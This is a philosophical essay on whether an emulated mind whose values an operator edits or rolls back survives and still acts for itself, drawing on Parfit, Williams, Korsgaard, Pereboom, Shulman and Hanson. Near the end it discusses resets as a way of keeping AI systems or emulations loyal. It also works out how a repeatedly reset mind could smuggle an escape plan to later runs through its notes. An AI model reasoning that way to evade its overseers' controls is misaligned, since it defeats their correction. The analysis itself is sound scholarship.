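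Williams then tells half of the story again. Your captor says that he will torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this warning, that you will have forgotten everything else too, and that you will have false memories of another life. None of this comforts you. Finally he says that he will copy those memories from a man who is alive now. The prospect is now worse, because you expect to go mad as well as to suffer. Yet this is what happens to A's body in the first story.

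To find out where the fear ought to stop, Williams sets out six cases, each ending in torture for the person with A's body:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. A's character changes too.
3. A acquires invented memories.
4. The new memories and character fit B's life.
5. They come from B's brain, and B stays as he was.
6. B also receives A's memories and character.

Person A plainly has reason to be afraid in the first case, and Williams finds no later step that removes it. The sixth case differs from the fifth only in what happens to somebody else. His principle is that nothing about a person's psychology, short of unconsciousness or something similar, prevents her from being the one who feels a future pain.

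The operator might tell Mara that Monday will be agonising, and that on Sunday night the operator will replace her love of teaching with a love of sales figures. Learning about the edit gives her no reason to stop dreading Monday. If she is right to dread it, she is right to expect to survive the edit, so her values are not essential to her survival.

This works for pain because pain hurts whatever a person's character. Williams points out that other fears are different. A man terrified of heights has less reason to dread standing on a mountain next week if someone will cure him first. Similarly, if Mara dreads a day of selling because it would bore her, she loses that reason when she learns that she will enjoy it. She may still be appalled at becoming someone who enjoys it, just as many people are appalled at the thought of going contentedly mad, although they know it would not distress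 them at the time.

Williams tentatively concludes that if he were A and choosing selfishly, he would send the pain to B's body. He thinks this would be risky and that someone may yet show what is wrong with the principle.

### Parfit's three spectra

Parfit makes the argument stronger before he answers it. He imagines a surgeon with many switches, each of which replaces a few of Parfit's memories and traits with Napoleon's. Parfit would clearly survive the first switch, and it is hard to believe that such a small change could make the difference between life and death at any later one. So it seems that he would survive them all, and that psychological continuity is unnecessary for survival.

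But the same reasoning applies to the body. In a second series of cases, scientists replace 1 per cent of the cells in his brain and body with exact duplicates, then 2 per cent, and so on up to a complete replica made of new matter. Again, no particular percentage seems fatal, which suggests that physical continuity is unnecessary too.

The third series combines the two. In each successive case, the scientists replace more of his cells with different ones, making the resulting person more like the film star Greta Garbo in body and mind. At the far end, they destroy him and build a replica of Garbo at thirty. Nobody could say that he survives that. So either one more cell and one more trait would kill him at some exact point that no evidence could ever reveal, or the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer in some of the middle cases.

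Parfit accepts the second option. He compares the middle cases to a pile of sand that is neither clearly a heap nor clearly not one. Once someone knows how many grains are in the pile, there is no further fact to learn about whether it is really a heap. Likewise, someone who knew which cells, memories and traits would carry over would know everything about what was going to happen. On views of this kind, which he calls reductionist, a person's survival consists in such particular facts, much as a nation's existence consists in its citizens living together on its territory.

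Williams had already argued that this sort of answer is useless to a frightened person. If it is undecidable whether a future pain will be mine, I cannot expect it, because I cannot expect a pain that is neither mine nor someone else's. Parfit agrees that his own conclusion is very hard to believe.

He still seems to have the better argument about identity, because it is even harder to believe that changing one last cell would kill a person and that no one could discover which cell it was. But he doesn't say how Mara should feel on a Sunday night when the operator plans to rewrite half her mind. She doesn't need his guidance for a single edit to her values, since both philosophers would expect her to still exist on Monday.

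The speed of the changes creates a further difficulty. Suppose the operator makes twenty edits over twenty weeks, each with new targets. None of the original links remains, but the chain is intact, so Mara survives under the Psychological Criterion. If the operator had destroyed all the links in one night, she would not have survived under that criterion, even if the resulting mind had the same values. It seems odd for her survival to depend on the operator's timetable. The reductionist can reply that the two cases really do differ, since in the slow one each week's Mara remembers the week before and carries out some of that week's plans, and that little else depends on whether we call the result survival.

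### What is the body of a program?

Some philosophers hold that a person's survival depends only on physical continuity. One version requires enough of the person's brain to continue as the brain of a living person. Another, animalism, holds that each of us is a biological organism and lasts as long as the organism does. Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, imagines a quiet, churchgoing man who wakes up one morning loud-mouthed, blasphemous and bullying. On these views he is the same man with a new character, and his old values were never essential to his existence.

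Mara's brain and body are gone, so on a strict bodily view, the woman who was scanned has died. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 22 people who work on preserving the dead for future revival. They thought emulation was the revival method most likely to arrive first, but they disagreed about whether it would really revive anyone. Even if Mara has died, the emulation could still be a person with its own conditions for survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that gods or angels, if they existed, might persist under different conditions from ours.

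If the computer is Mara's body, no edit could kill her, but moving her to another machine would, even though she would notice nothing. Engineers could perhaps avoid killing her by replacing the machine one part at a time. Parfit mentions a wooden ship that remains the same ship through fifty years of repairs, although none of the original wood is left.

The stored pattern of numbers is a worse candidate for what Mara is. The exact pattern changes whenever she learns a pupil's name, so if she were that pattern, she would stop existing each time she learned one. A general type, of which any sufficiently similar program would be an instance, is also a poor candidate. A type is abstract, like a number, and as Parfit observes, it can neither stop existing nor love anybody.

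That leaves the running process, in which each state of the program produces the next, and this seems the most plausible choice. It could survive a pause, since we usually say that a watch survives being taken apart for repair. Williams himself thought it would be exaggerated to deny that a man kept his memories if someone stored the information from his brain in a device, repaired the brain, and then put the information back.

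On this view, a single value edit leaves the process running and Mara alive. But after a complete rewrite, hardly anything in the new state would come from the old one, so it would be doubtful whether the same process had continued. The process also passes her memories, beliefs and desires from one state to the next. A bodily view of an emulation therefore starts to resemble Parfit's psychological view, although the two philosophers contrasted these views sharply for human beings.

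The answer may matter less than it seems. Gurba (2023) reports in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* that Eric Olson and David Shoemaker think being the same individual may be a biological matter, while responsibility and concern for one's own future may depend on psychological continuity. Gurba disagrees, and argues that any account of identity has ethical consequences. If Olson and Shoemaker are right, we could settle what Mara's body is without learning whether she should think of next year as part of her own future.

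### The Russian who might lose his ideals

Parfit goes further and argues that identity is not what matters in survival. How much someone should care about her relation to a future person depends on how closely connected they will be and on what she thinks of that person's characteristics. He would be glad if hypnosis removed his laziness, his untidiness and his fear of flying, although he would then be less closely connected to his future self. But if only the struggle for socialism and the music of Wagner gave his life meaning, he might regard merging with a conservative who hated Wagner as nearly as bad as death, because the resulting person would have no firm political allegiance and no ear for music.

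By this standard, losing one value could be a catastrophe for Mara even though she survives it. Derek Parfit gives the example of a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his corrupted later self.

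In Parfit's example, a young Russian nobleman arranges to give away land he will inherit, and his wife promises not to let him revoke the gift, even if he later asks her to. In middle age he does ask. His wife may feel that she cannot be released from her promise, because the man she made it to is no longer there to release her. Parfit finds this natural, but he does not claim that the husband has literally died. He compares talk of successive selves to the way historians divide England's past into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor periods. On this view, the ideals were essential to the husband's earlier self, but the person survives their loss.

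Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that even this goes too far. When the husband stops being a socialist, he keeps many of his memories, traits and other projects, and his wife made her promise to a whole man, not to his politics. Beck adds that if one self cannot bind another, the young man had no right to give away his later self's land. The wife has presumably changed in twenty years too, so her promise may not bind her. She may not even be his wife, since she made her marriage vows to a man who, on this view, no longer exists.

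Some of this is mischievous, but the first objection is serious for Mara. She might ask her friends to regard her as gone if she ever stops caring about teaching. If an edit to her values then made her stop caring, they would be mourning someone who still remembered their birthdays and laughed at the same jokes. They could reasonably miss what she had been without thinking she was dead.

Successive selves are also easier to pick out when there is a sudden break. The Russian's wife can point to what her husband used to believe and what he believes now. If Mara changes by 5 per cent every Sunday, her friends could not name a week when the old Mara disappeared. For gradual changes, Parfit recommends speaking of degrees of connectedness. He imagines people with everlasting bodies whose memories, plans and characters fade over about five hundred years. One of them may say that he once explored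 the Himalayas, yet remember nothing about it and have none of the explorer's ambitions. An operator who edits Mara weekly could weaken her connection to her earlier self that much in a few years.

### A life story and a reason to go on

Narrative theories offer another way to describe what she would lose. Schechtman (2011), in *Personal identity*, explains that these theories treat persons as narrative in form and define the unity of a person's life as the unity of a story. Schechtman is also known for separating the question of survival from what she calls the characterization question, which is about the properties that make someone the person she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to asking "Who am I?" in the hope of a revealing psychological answer.

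Mara would once have said she was a teacher. After one value edit, she can still tell a connected story in which she taught for thirty years and then the operator changed what she wanted. After fifty edits, the story would be closer to a list. What she wanted in March would explain almost nothing about what she did in May, because the operator would have changed her values in between. So a narrative theory requires some intelligible connection between her values over time, though it need not require her to keep any one of them.

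The story a person tells about their own life can be false. A man convinced he is Napoleon may define himself by being an emperor. If the operator erased Mara's memories of teaching and supplied memories of a long career in sales, her life would still seem unified to her. Someone who thinks this would be a loss must want the story to be true as well as coherent.

None of these theories makes a love of teaching, or any other particular value, a condition of Mara's survival. The Russian comes nearest to doing so, but he needs a special sense of "cease to exist". Williams gave values a much larger part in explaining why anyone would want to survive. In a 1973 essay on immortality, he distinguished categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living, from desires she has only on the assumption that she will be alive, such as wanting to be comfortable. He thought that an endless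 life would be worth wanting only if it was suitably related to the person's present aims.

If Mara lives for teaching, the promise of fifty happy years in sales offers her little. The satisfactions will be hers, but they will answer to desires that did not grow out of any she has now. A teacher who gradually turns to writing textbooks is in a better position, because the new project continues something of the old one. Reasons to dread pain do not depend on such a connection, so by Williams's earlier argument Mara has reason to dread every painful hour of those fifty years, even if she has little reason to want the rest.

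## Does a mind edited by someone else still act for itself?

Even if Mara survives an edit to her values, what she does afterwards may not be her own doing. After the edit, she wakes on Monday wanting better sales figures, rings a head teacher and persuades him to buy forty licences for the company's lessons. She chose her arguments and words to serve an aim the operator had given her, and without the edit she would have spent the morning teaching.

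### One life to lead

Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), replies to Parfit by starting from what people do instead of what they experience. She first asks what makes someone one person at a single moment. Everyone has conflicting desires. In one case she mentions, after surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of a man's brain, he pushed his wife away with one hand while reaching to embrace her with the other. A person has only one body to act with, so they have to settle such conflicts. When they deliberate, they also think of themselves as something over and above their desires that chooses between those desires for reasons. According to Korsgaard, these practical demands make a person one agent, even if Parfit is right that no deep fact underlies their identity.

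The same demands extend over time, because most of what people care about, such as bringing up a child or having a career, takes a while to do. Korsgaard concludes that people usually get the explanation backwards: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." Parfit compared a person to a nation, but Korsgaard prefers the comparison with a state, which exists only once its citizens have adopted a way of making decisions together.

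On this account, it doesn't matter which computer Mara runs on. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a society that copies everyone over thirty into new matter once a year. Korsgaard accepts that each series of copies would be one person, since it could carry out plans and keep up friendships.

Frequent resets are more of a threat. If Mara needs six weeks to teach a class fractions and the operator gives her a new value every Sunday, she can't rely on next week's Mara to finish what she starts. She can still carry out plans that take a few days, but a longer plan will succeed only if she keeps finding a reason to continue, such as a promise to the children that she still feels bound by.

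The operator could also use edits to keep Mara working on a long plan. If the company wanted a hundred schools to sign up by June, it could renew her interest in sales every Sunday, and she would work steadily towards that target all term. This would not satisfy Korsgaard, who thinks some links between a person's past and present matter more than others. For her, a conviction that Mara has reached or endorsed counts for more than one that has merely lasted. Mara stays continuous as an agent through any change she makes in herself, however drastic. Korsgaard would even accept surgery to cure cowardice if the coward chose it out of a real wish to be brave. But she thinks a person changed by wholly external forces loses the kind of continuity that matters.

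Korsgaard also allows that several people can act together as a single agent. One could therefore say that the company is the agent pursuing the hundred schools, and that Mara is one of its parts.

She admits that changing oneself is hard to separate from being changed, as when a tragedy transforms someone, and she leaves the problem open. Another difficulty is that her argument starts from what a person needs. Mara needs to be one agent for six weeks to teach fractions, but that doesn't guarantee she will be.

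### Ann, Beth and the dean

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the best-known case of an overnight change of values. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but, after years of careful thought, values many things above philosophy. The dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann. He also hires brainwashers to instil Ann's values in Beth and remove any that compete with them. Beth becomes as industrious as Ann. When she reflects critically on her new way of life, she fully approves of it, as Ann does of hers.

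Philosophers disagree about whether Beth now acts autonomously. On structural accounts, all that matters is how a person's will is organised now. Frankfurt, for example, asks whether someone wants to be moved by the desires that move her, and by that test Beth is as free as Ann. On historical accounts, it also matters how she acquired her values. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and revise her values and left her practically unable to shed the new ones. He makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves, which would cover Korsgaard's coward.

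The structural verdict is harder to accept when the new values are vicious. In a later case from Mele, manipulators turn a woman, again called Beth, into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If she kills someone the next day, a structural account seems to imply that she is as much to blame as Manson would be.

Matheson (2014), in *Compatibilism and personal identity*, argues that historical accounts are just as counterintuitive once one considers thought experiments like those about personal identity. The operator's two copies of Mara may be an example. If both copies decide to teach on Monday for the same reasons, it would be strange to call one free and the other a victim of manipulation. A historical account might do so, because the copy on the second machine came into existence only on Sunday night and arguably never formed her love of teaching.

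Beth still has her memories, and a change of values alone does not seem to end a person's existence, so we probably can't explain her case by saying that the old Beth has gone and a different person now has her job. Even if that were true, it would show only that the old Beth is not to blame for what the new one does, and the new one might still be perfectly free.

Matheson argues instead that personal identity is irrelevant to moral responsibility. He thinks that someone with an implanted "moral personality" is responsible for what they do, and he questions the usual assumption that responsibility belongs to the whole person. On a view like this, if Mara lied to the head teacher to make her sale, we could blame the sales-minded character she had at the time without deciding whether she was the same Mara. But if the operator restores her old values a week later, she will remember the lie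 and may want to apologise for it, although the character that told it no longer exists. It is hard to see what she would be apologising for if the blame belonged only to that character.

### Professor Plum and his neuroscientists

Derk Pereboom's best-known case is closer to repeated resetting than the dean's single intervention is. In his 2001 version, neuroscientists create a man called Professor Plum and control him with something like radio, producing his every state from moment to moment. Just before Plum starts to think about what to do, they press a series of buttons that make his reasoning selfish, and he decides to kill Ms White.

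Plum seems to meet the conditions philosophers usually set for free action. No irresistible urge drives him, he wants to have the desire he acts on, and killing for selfish reasons is in character. He would sometimes have chosen differently if the reasons had been different, and he usually behaves morally when he has less to gain. Pereboom still expects us to say that Plum isn't responsible.

Pereboom then changes the story in stages. In the second case, the neuroscientists program Plum to be selfish but can't control him directly afterwards. In the third, his family and community train him to be selfish when he is too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. If none of these changes makes Plum responsible for what he does, then nobody in a world like that is responsible for anything. Compatibilists, who think that people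 can be responsible even if their actions are determined, have to find a change that does make him responsible.

Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, finds a difference between Plum and an ordinary person by asking what causes Plum's thoughts in the first case. In an ordinary person, each brain state helps cause the next. If the neuroscientists choose and produce all of Plum's states, none of his states causes another. His thoughts follow one another as they would in real deliberation, but only because the neuroscientists arranged them in that order. Demetriou calls this suppressive manipulation. She concludes that Plum is not an agent while it lasts, so he acts neither freely nor unfreely.

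Plum would not be an agent even if the neuroscientists happened to choose exactly the thoughts he would have had anyway. But he could be one if each of his states caused them to press the button for the next, because they would then just be an unusual link in his own chain of thought.

This distinction applies to an emulation. Normally the program calculates Mara's next state from her current one and what she sees and hears. An operator who did the same calculation by hand would leave her agency intact. If the operator instead overwrote her whole state a thousand times a second from a script written in advance, the result would be more like a film of Mara than like her making decisions.

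Matheson (*In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, 2015) replies that the neuroscientists don't have to break the connections between Plum's thoughts. Once they have started him reasoning selfishly, they could monitor his brain and add a push only when he wavers. Matheson compares them to a friend who keeps badgering someone to do something they have half agreed to. A brain state never produces the next one alone, because the person's surroundings also contribute. Sudden interruptions are ordinary too. If the sound of his window smashing ends Matheson's thoughts about philosophy, he is still an agent.

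Demetriou seems right about an operator who replaces every one of Mara's states, and Matheson seems right about one who only influences them. So the number of interventions is a poor guide to whether she is still an agent. We would need to know how much her own states still help produce later ones.

In 2014, Pereboom answered Demetriou with a new version of the first case, in which the neuroscientists do much less. Plum is already selfish, and they press a button that strengthens his selfish reasoning. He would not have killed White if they hadn't. Demetriou's objection does not apply to this version, because Plum's decision comes mostly from his own habits of thought. But Matheson, a compatibilist, thinks the new case is much less convincing. He argues that a motivational poster might have had the same effect on Plum, and we wouldn't excuse a murderer because of a poster. He still believes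 that Plum in the 2001 version is not responsible, even if he is an agent. On that view, Mara could be an agent after an edit and still not be acting for herself.

### What people object to in manipulation

Pereboom relies on readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible, but they might agree for different reasons. They might think his values ultimately came from someone else, which would count against compatibilism. Or they might assume the manipulation damaged his mind, which compatibilists can accept as an excuse.

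In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada (2011) gave 240 people a story about Bill, who thinks carefully, decides to kill a Mrs White and afterwards wholeheartedly endorses what he did. Half of them read that a Dr Z had taken Bill from an orphanage as a baby and planned his whole upbringing so that he would want Mrs White dead. The others read that Dr Z had intended to do this, but that another family adopted Bill first and he came to hate Mrs White by chance. Only 36 per cent of the first group agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 91 per cent of the second.

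The participants also rated how far Bill had acted on false or missing information, and how far the killing conflicted with who he was deep down. In Sripada's statistical model, these two judgements accounted for 82 per cent of the effect of manipulation on judgements of free will, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant. In a second study, 120 people read the manipulation story with an extra paragraph in which Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and had core values that permitted killing her. This time 66 per cent said he acted of his own free will. Sripada concludes that people mainly object to psychological damage and care much less about where someone's values came from.

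Björnsson, in *Outsourcing the deep self*, noted that two of the three statements about who Bill was deep down also mentioned Dr Z's influence. One of them said that Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to", and someone could agree with that because they objected to the source of Bill's desire. Björnsson removed these references and repeated the experiment with 361 people, of whom 301 answered two questions about the story correctly. He found that 43 per cent of the effect of manipulation did not go through either of Sripada's two judgements. The data also fitted the reverse explanation better, in which people first think that factors outside Bill's control explain the killing and then infer that it did not reflect his true self.

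Björnsson's wording is a fairer test, so people probably do care where values come from, but they don't seem to treat an outside source as a complete excuse. Björnsson's participants gave the manipulated Bill an average of 5.1 and the other Bill 6.6, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher scores meant that Bill was freer and more responsible.

These findings are about what people think, and people could be wrong. Bill's case also differs from Mara's, because he was a baby when Dr Z took him and had no considered values to replace. Mara had taught for thirty years, and anyone who knew this would have a definite idea of what she was like deep down and might well judge her less free than Bill.

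### One edit, an edit every week, an edit before every decision

Suppose first that the operator gives Mara her interest in sales and then leaves her alone for ten years. By Demetriou's standard she is an agent from the first morning, since each of her thoughts grows out of earlier ones. Frankfurt would go further and allow that she may act freely. In a passage that Sripada quotes, he sees no reason to deny this of someone whose manipulator gives them a stable character and afterwards alters it rarely or never. Mele would disagree, at least about the first Monday, when Mara has had no chance to examine her new ambition or give it up.

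With an edit every week, Frankfurt's condition that alterations be rare no longer holds. Mara still reasons and acts normally from Monday to Saturday, so an observer who knew her for only one week might think her as free as anyone else. But her thinking can't have a lasting influence on her values. If she concluded during the week that selling was a waste of her life, that conclusion would make no difference after Sunday night. Most people can change what they care about by thinking about it, at least slowly and to some extent. Mara would have lost that ability, even if she was happy with every value the operator gave her.

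The operator could edit Mara before every decision in several ways. If the operator writes the whole decision into her, Demetriou is right that she has not decided anything. The operator might instead strengthen one of her desires, as in Pereboom's newer case. Suppose she is choosing between staying late with a struggling pupil and going to a sales meeting, and the operator makes the meeting more appealing until she picks it. Doing this once might be no worse than showing her a persuasive poster.

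If the operator does this every time, Mara's reasons no longer affect the outcome. If the pupil had been in more serious trouble, the operator would have made the meeting even more appealing. Philosophers who hold structural views can therefore say that she is unfree without mentioning her history, as long as they require free choices to respond to reasons. This helps their case, because this version looks like the clearest loss of agency of the three, apart from writing in the decision itself.

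The operator could also watch Mara's decisions and interfere only if she was about to make one the operator didn't want. Frankfurt argued in 1969 that someone in this position can be responsible for what she does, as long as the watcher never steps in. If he is right, Mara might act for herself on the ninety-nine days when the operator only watches, and not on the hundredth, when the operator interferes, even though she couldn't have done anything else on any of those days.

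### Whether an imposed value can become her own

Everyone gets their first values from other people, so a value that came from outside can still become someone's own. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, approaches Frankfurt's account through "Reasons to Be Cheerful", a story by Greg Egan about a man who has lost the ability to feel pleasure. Doctors give him an implant modelled on the brains of thousands of dead men, and at first he enjoys everything that any of them enjoyed. He then gets a control that lets him choose his own tastes, but he has only other people's tastes to choose with, which is an extreme form of what happens to everyone growing up.

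One test of whether a value is someone's own is how well it fits with the rest of their mind. Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, proposes that a mental state is someone's own if it belongs to a coherent set of psychological states or partly depends on one. By this test, Mara's interest in sales would probably not be hers on the first Monday, because it would conflict with her memories of teaching, her habits and most of her friendships. Ten years later it may fit better. She may have colleagues she is fond of, a talent for negotiating that she is proud of, and reasons she can give her sister, who thinks she should have stayed in teaching.

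But coherence seems too easy to produce to be enough on its own. A skilled operator could install the pride, the answer and a fondness for the colleagues on the same Sunday night, and Mara's new ambition would fit perfectly the next morning. It helps to add a condition about the value's history. Korsgaard allows that a desire which simply arose in someone can become more truly theirs if they endorse it on reflection. That reflection counts for more if it draws on something the operator left alone, and Mara must be able to reject the value. If she has reconsidered her sales career several times over ten years in the light of her older commitments, and could have left it, there is little reason to keep calling the ambition the operator's.

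Time can therefore make her enthusiasm for sales more her own only if the operator stops intervening. If the operator restored it whenever it faded, it would be no more hers after thirty years.

The same applies to a value that was Mara's from the beginning. If each night the operator removes her doubts about teaching, and she would otherwise have quit by Christmas, then she is teaching in January because the operator wants her to, even though she still loves the work and can explain why.

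## Does returning a mind to a saved state preserve its values or end a life?

The operator could roll Mara back to a saved state instead of finding and removing her doubts every night. Suppose it saves her on a Sunday when she is keen, lets her teach until Friday, and then restores Sunday's state. This erases any doubts she developed during the week.

Restoring Mara to Sunday's saved state preserves her values on any account of what a value is, because the restored Mara has all the desires, judgements and policies that she had on Sunday. It is less clear what has happened to the Mara who was teaching on Friday afternoon.

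### A workforce from one saved copy

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how an organisation could use saved states on a large scale. People work much better when they are rested and interested. An operator could therefore save an emulation regularly, find the state in which it worked best, and start a fresh copy from that state for each short task. The operator would delete each copy when it finished and use the computer for the next one. Shulman suggested that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks shorter than about an hour.

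An operator could use the same method to produce workers whose motives it trusted. It would first give copies of one saved state psychological tests, put them in staged situations and inspect their software. Every copy starts with the same loyalties, so the results from a few would apply to all of them at the start, but their values might diverge as they had different experiences. To prevent this, the operator would run each copy for a limited time, delete it and start another from the tested state. In Shulman's version the copies consent to this. He uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

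Shulman thought a government could staff its army, civil service and police with such copies, and could use them to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent. He also suggested that rival countries might admit each other's inspectors if someone regularly returned the inspectors to a saved state, so that they could not use what they had learned to plan an attack. Rollback is useful in that case because it removes knowledge. Mara's operator wants to remove only her doubts, but a rollback also removes what she has learned about her pupils.

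In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson does not dispute that frequent replacement would keep the copies' values alike, but he thinks the loss of learning could greatly reduce innovation. Workers adapt to their jobs, and there may be no easy way to combine what several of them have learned in a single mind. Suppose one copy of Mara spent a year with seven-year-olds and another spent it with teenagers. Each would become better at her own job than the original, but the operator might be unable to put both improvements into one saved state, and rolling both copies back would erase what each had learned.

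Hanson also doubts that employers need workers who share their values so closely. Contracts, property rights and trade already let people with different aims work together, and an emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed. Those terms might be harsh; in Hanson's example, the copy's life ends when it can no longer pay to live.

Hanson (2016) predicts in *The Age of Em* that short-lived copies of emulated minds, which he calls spurs, will do most of the work. An emulation makes a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur retires or ends by the close of it. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but lose the chance to learn from their tasks. Hanson expects emulations to see a spur's end as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as a death.

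That is a prediction about attitudes, and an attitude can be widespread without being correct. Emulations who thought ending a spur was a death would make few spurs and lose work to those who didn't mind. Eventually, most working emulations would be comfortable with ending copies, whether or not they had good reason to be. Mara also has no choice, since the operator decides which weeks she won't remember.

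*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) considers resets as a way for an institution to keep AI systems or emulated people loyal to its original goals for a very long time. According to the paper, an institution could not act competently if it constantly reset all its minds. Instead, it might let some of them keep learning under the supervision of copies that had learned less, and start a fresh copy of the original for difficult decisions. But saved states go out of date. If the operator had saved Mara ten years ago, she would have to learn how schools had changed since then before she could give a useful opinion, and what she learned might change her values. The paper also warns that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems.

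### Notes for the next run

In 2011 a contributor to an online forum proposed using resets to keep one very powerful person good. The plan was to find a scientist with the ethics of Gandhi and the intellect of Einstein, emulate them, and run the emulation at very high speed with the mission of taking over the world for everyone's benefit. After each hour it experienced, the emulation would return to its original state, so it would have little time to become corrupt. Each run could leave information for the next only in a virtual book or library.

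Suppose the operator puts Mara on this schedule while she designs a new course on fractions. Each run lasts 60 minutes and adds one page to the notes, and a page takes two minutes to read. Run n therefore begins with 2(n − 1) minutes of reading, and Mara has the rest of the hour for work.

| Run | Minutes of reading | Minutes left for work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 2 | 58 |
| 10 | 18 | 42 |
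| 20 | 38 | 22 |
| 30 | 58 | 2 |
| 31 | 60 | 0 |

After thirty runs there are thirty pages, and the thirty-first Mara spends her whole hour reading them. The first thirty runs provide fifteen and a half hours of working time in total, and no later run can add to it.

It would help if Mara wrote less when she had less time. If she wrote at a rate of one page per hour of actual work, her working time would shrink by a thirtieth from each run to the next. It would never reach zero, but she would do less than thirty hours of work in total, no matter how many runs she had. The operator could instead limit the notes to ten pages. Mara would then always have at least 40 minutes to work, but once the notebook was full, she would have to delete something to add a page, without remembering why she had thought it worth keeping. Longer runs would help more, and someone who discussed the plan suggested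 a subjective week, though Mara can change her mind about a good deal in that time.

The notes can also carry the kind of change the operator is trying to prevent, because Mara can still persuade her successor even if she can only write in a book and can't edit her. Suppose that in the twelfth run Mara works out that the new course helps quick pupils and leaves slow ones further behind, decides she should not be writing it, and puts the argument on her page. The thirteenth Mara starts with her original enthusiasm, reads the page, and will probably agree, because she has the same mind that found the argument convincing an hour earlier.

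The operator could censor the notes and let through only results. But the slower pupils' poor test scores are a result, and they might change her mind without any argument. Hanson describes a much narrower channel, in which two spurs go into a sealed "safe" and only one bit, a yes or a no, comes out. One emulation can use this to show another that it would agree if it knew certain secrets, but Mara could not write a course on fractions that way.

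Parfit once left himself a note of this kind. He had taken sleeping pills that let him stay awake for an hour but left him with no memory of the second half of it. If he solved a practical problem during that half-hour, he would wake up without the intention to act on his solution, so he had to write himself a letter, as if to someone else, and put it where he was bound to notice it. He could not remember ever doing this, but he once found such a letter under his razor.

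The letter served partly as memory by carrying an intention from one day to the next, and Mara's notes would do the same. If they recorded more of her thinking, she would lose less in each rollback, but the rollbacks would also be less effective at keeping her values fixed.

Mara might also stop accepting the rollbacks. Every run starts with whatever willingness she had at the save, so boredom can't build up from one run to the next. But the notes could tell her how many runs there had been, and the nine-hundredth Mara might take the news worse than the second did. Any resentment would disappear at the end of the hour, but if she wrote an escape plan into the notes, a later Mara could carry it out. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing such a plan, the chance of at least one in 693 runs would be about a half (0.999^693 ≈ 0.5). At an hour each, those runs would take 29 subjective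 days.

### Death, amnesia or the end of a branch

People who discussed the plan disagreed about what a reset would do to the scientist. One called the resets mass murder. Another thought a reset would be more like surgically removing some memories from a patient in suspended animation.

If a rollback is a death, the Mara who taught on Friday dies that evening, and someone very like her teaches the class on Monday. The main reason to think a rollback is a death is that nothing in Monday's Mara comes from Friday's Mara. So if Mara is a running process, the operator has ended her and started another.

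If a rollback is amnesia, Mara survives but loses five days. Shulman observes that people who emphasise psychological similarity might think that being replaced by last night's copy is no worse for an emulation than waking up with no memory of a night's drinking. Hanson (1994) presented backups as a route to near immortality, since an emulation destroyed in an accident could have its latest backup installed in a new brain and body. The operator also restores Mara from a backup, but there has been no accident. A backup helps someone who is about to be destroyed anyway, but that doesn't make it harmless to stop Mara so that the backup can take her place.

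Parfit's work suggests a different description, in which Mara's life has branched. In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a machine makes a replica of him on Mars while he stays on Earth, where he will die of a heart attack within days. The replica will live for another forty years. It is plainly a different person, because it feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself. Yet Parfit denies that his prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death, since he thinks identity is not what matters in survival, and the replica will continue with his memories, aims and character.

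Mara's life branches at the Sunday save. One branch runs until Friday evening and stops, and on Monday the other starts from the same save. In Shulman's terms, Monday's Mara is a sibling of Friday's Mara, not a descendant, because both descend from Sunday's. He cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. But Shulman points out that the survey asked only about descendants. Friday's Mara is worse off than a traveller who used such a machine, because Monday's Mara will have none of her memories of the week.

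The order of steps in a rollback may seem to matter. Suppose the operator starts the saved copy on a second machine on Friday morning and switches off the older Mara that evening. For that day, two Maras exist and could talk to each other, and switching one off looks like killing her. If the operator switches off the older Mara before loading the save, the rollback looks more like amnesia.

Pruss (2020), in *Partial amnesia and fission*, argues that branching should not matter more when both branches exist at the same time. His example is Bob, who starts drinking at nine, passes out at midnight, and wakes up remembering nothing after ten. Bob's memories have branched, with one branch ending at midnight and the other skipping from ten to the next morning. Nobody would say that Bob died or that his body had contained two people. Pruss then imagines that Bob does some of his drinking in a time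 machine. After he passes out, it takes him back two hours and drops him in his bed, so that one Bob is asleep while the other is still drinking. It seems wrong to say that adding the time machine has killed him.

Pruss presents this as a serious problem for theories that base identity on memory. If the order of the operator's steps doesn't matter, then either rolling Mara back is as bad as switching off one of two coexisting Maras, or switching one of them off is no worse than Bob's night out. Bob's example favours the milder conclusion. Unlike Mara, though, Bob wakes up with the same brain that passed out at midnight, and it is probably still affected by the drinking. If this physical continuity is why we are sure that Bob survives, his case is a poor guide to whether a mind survives being restarted from a file.

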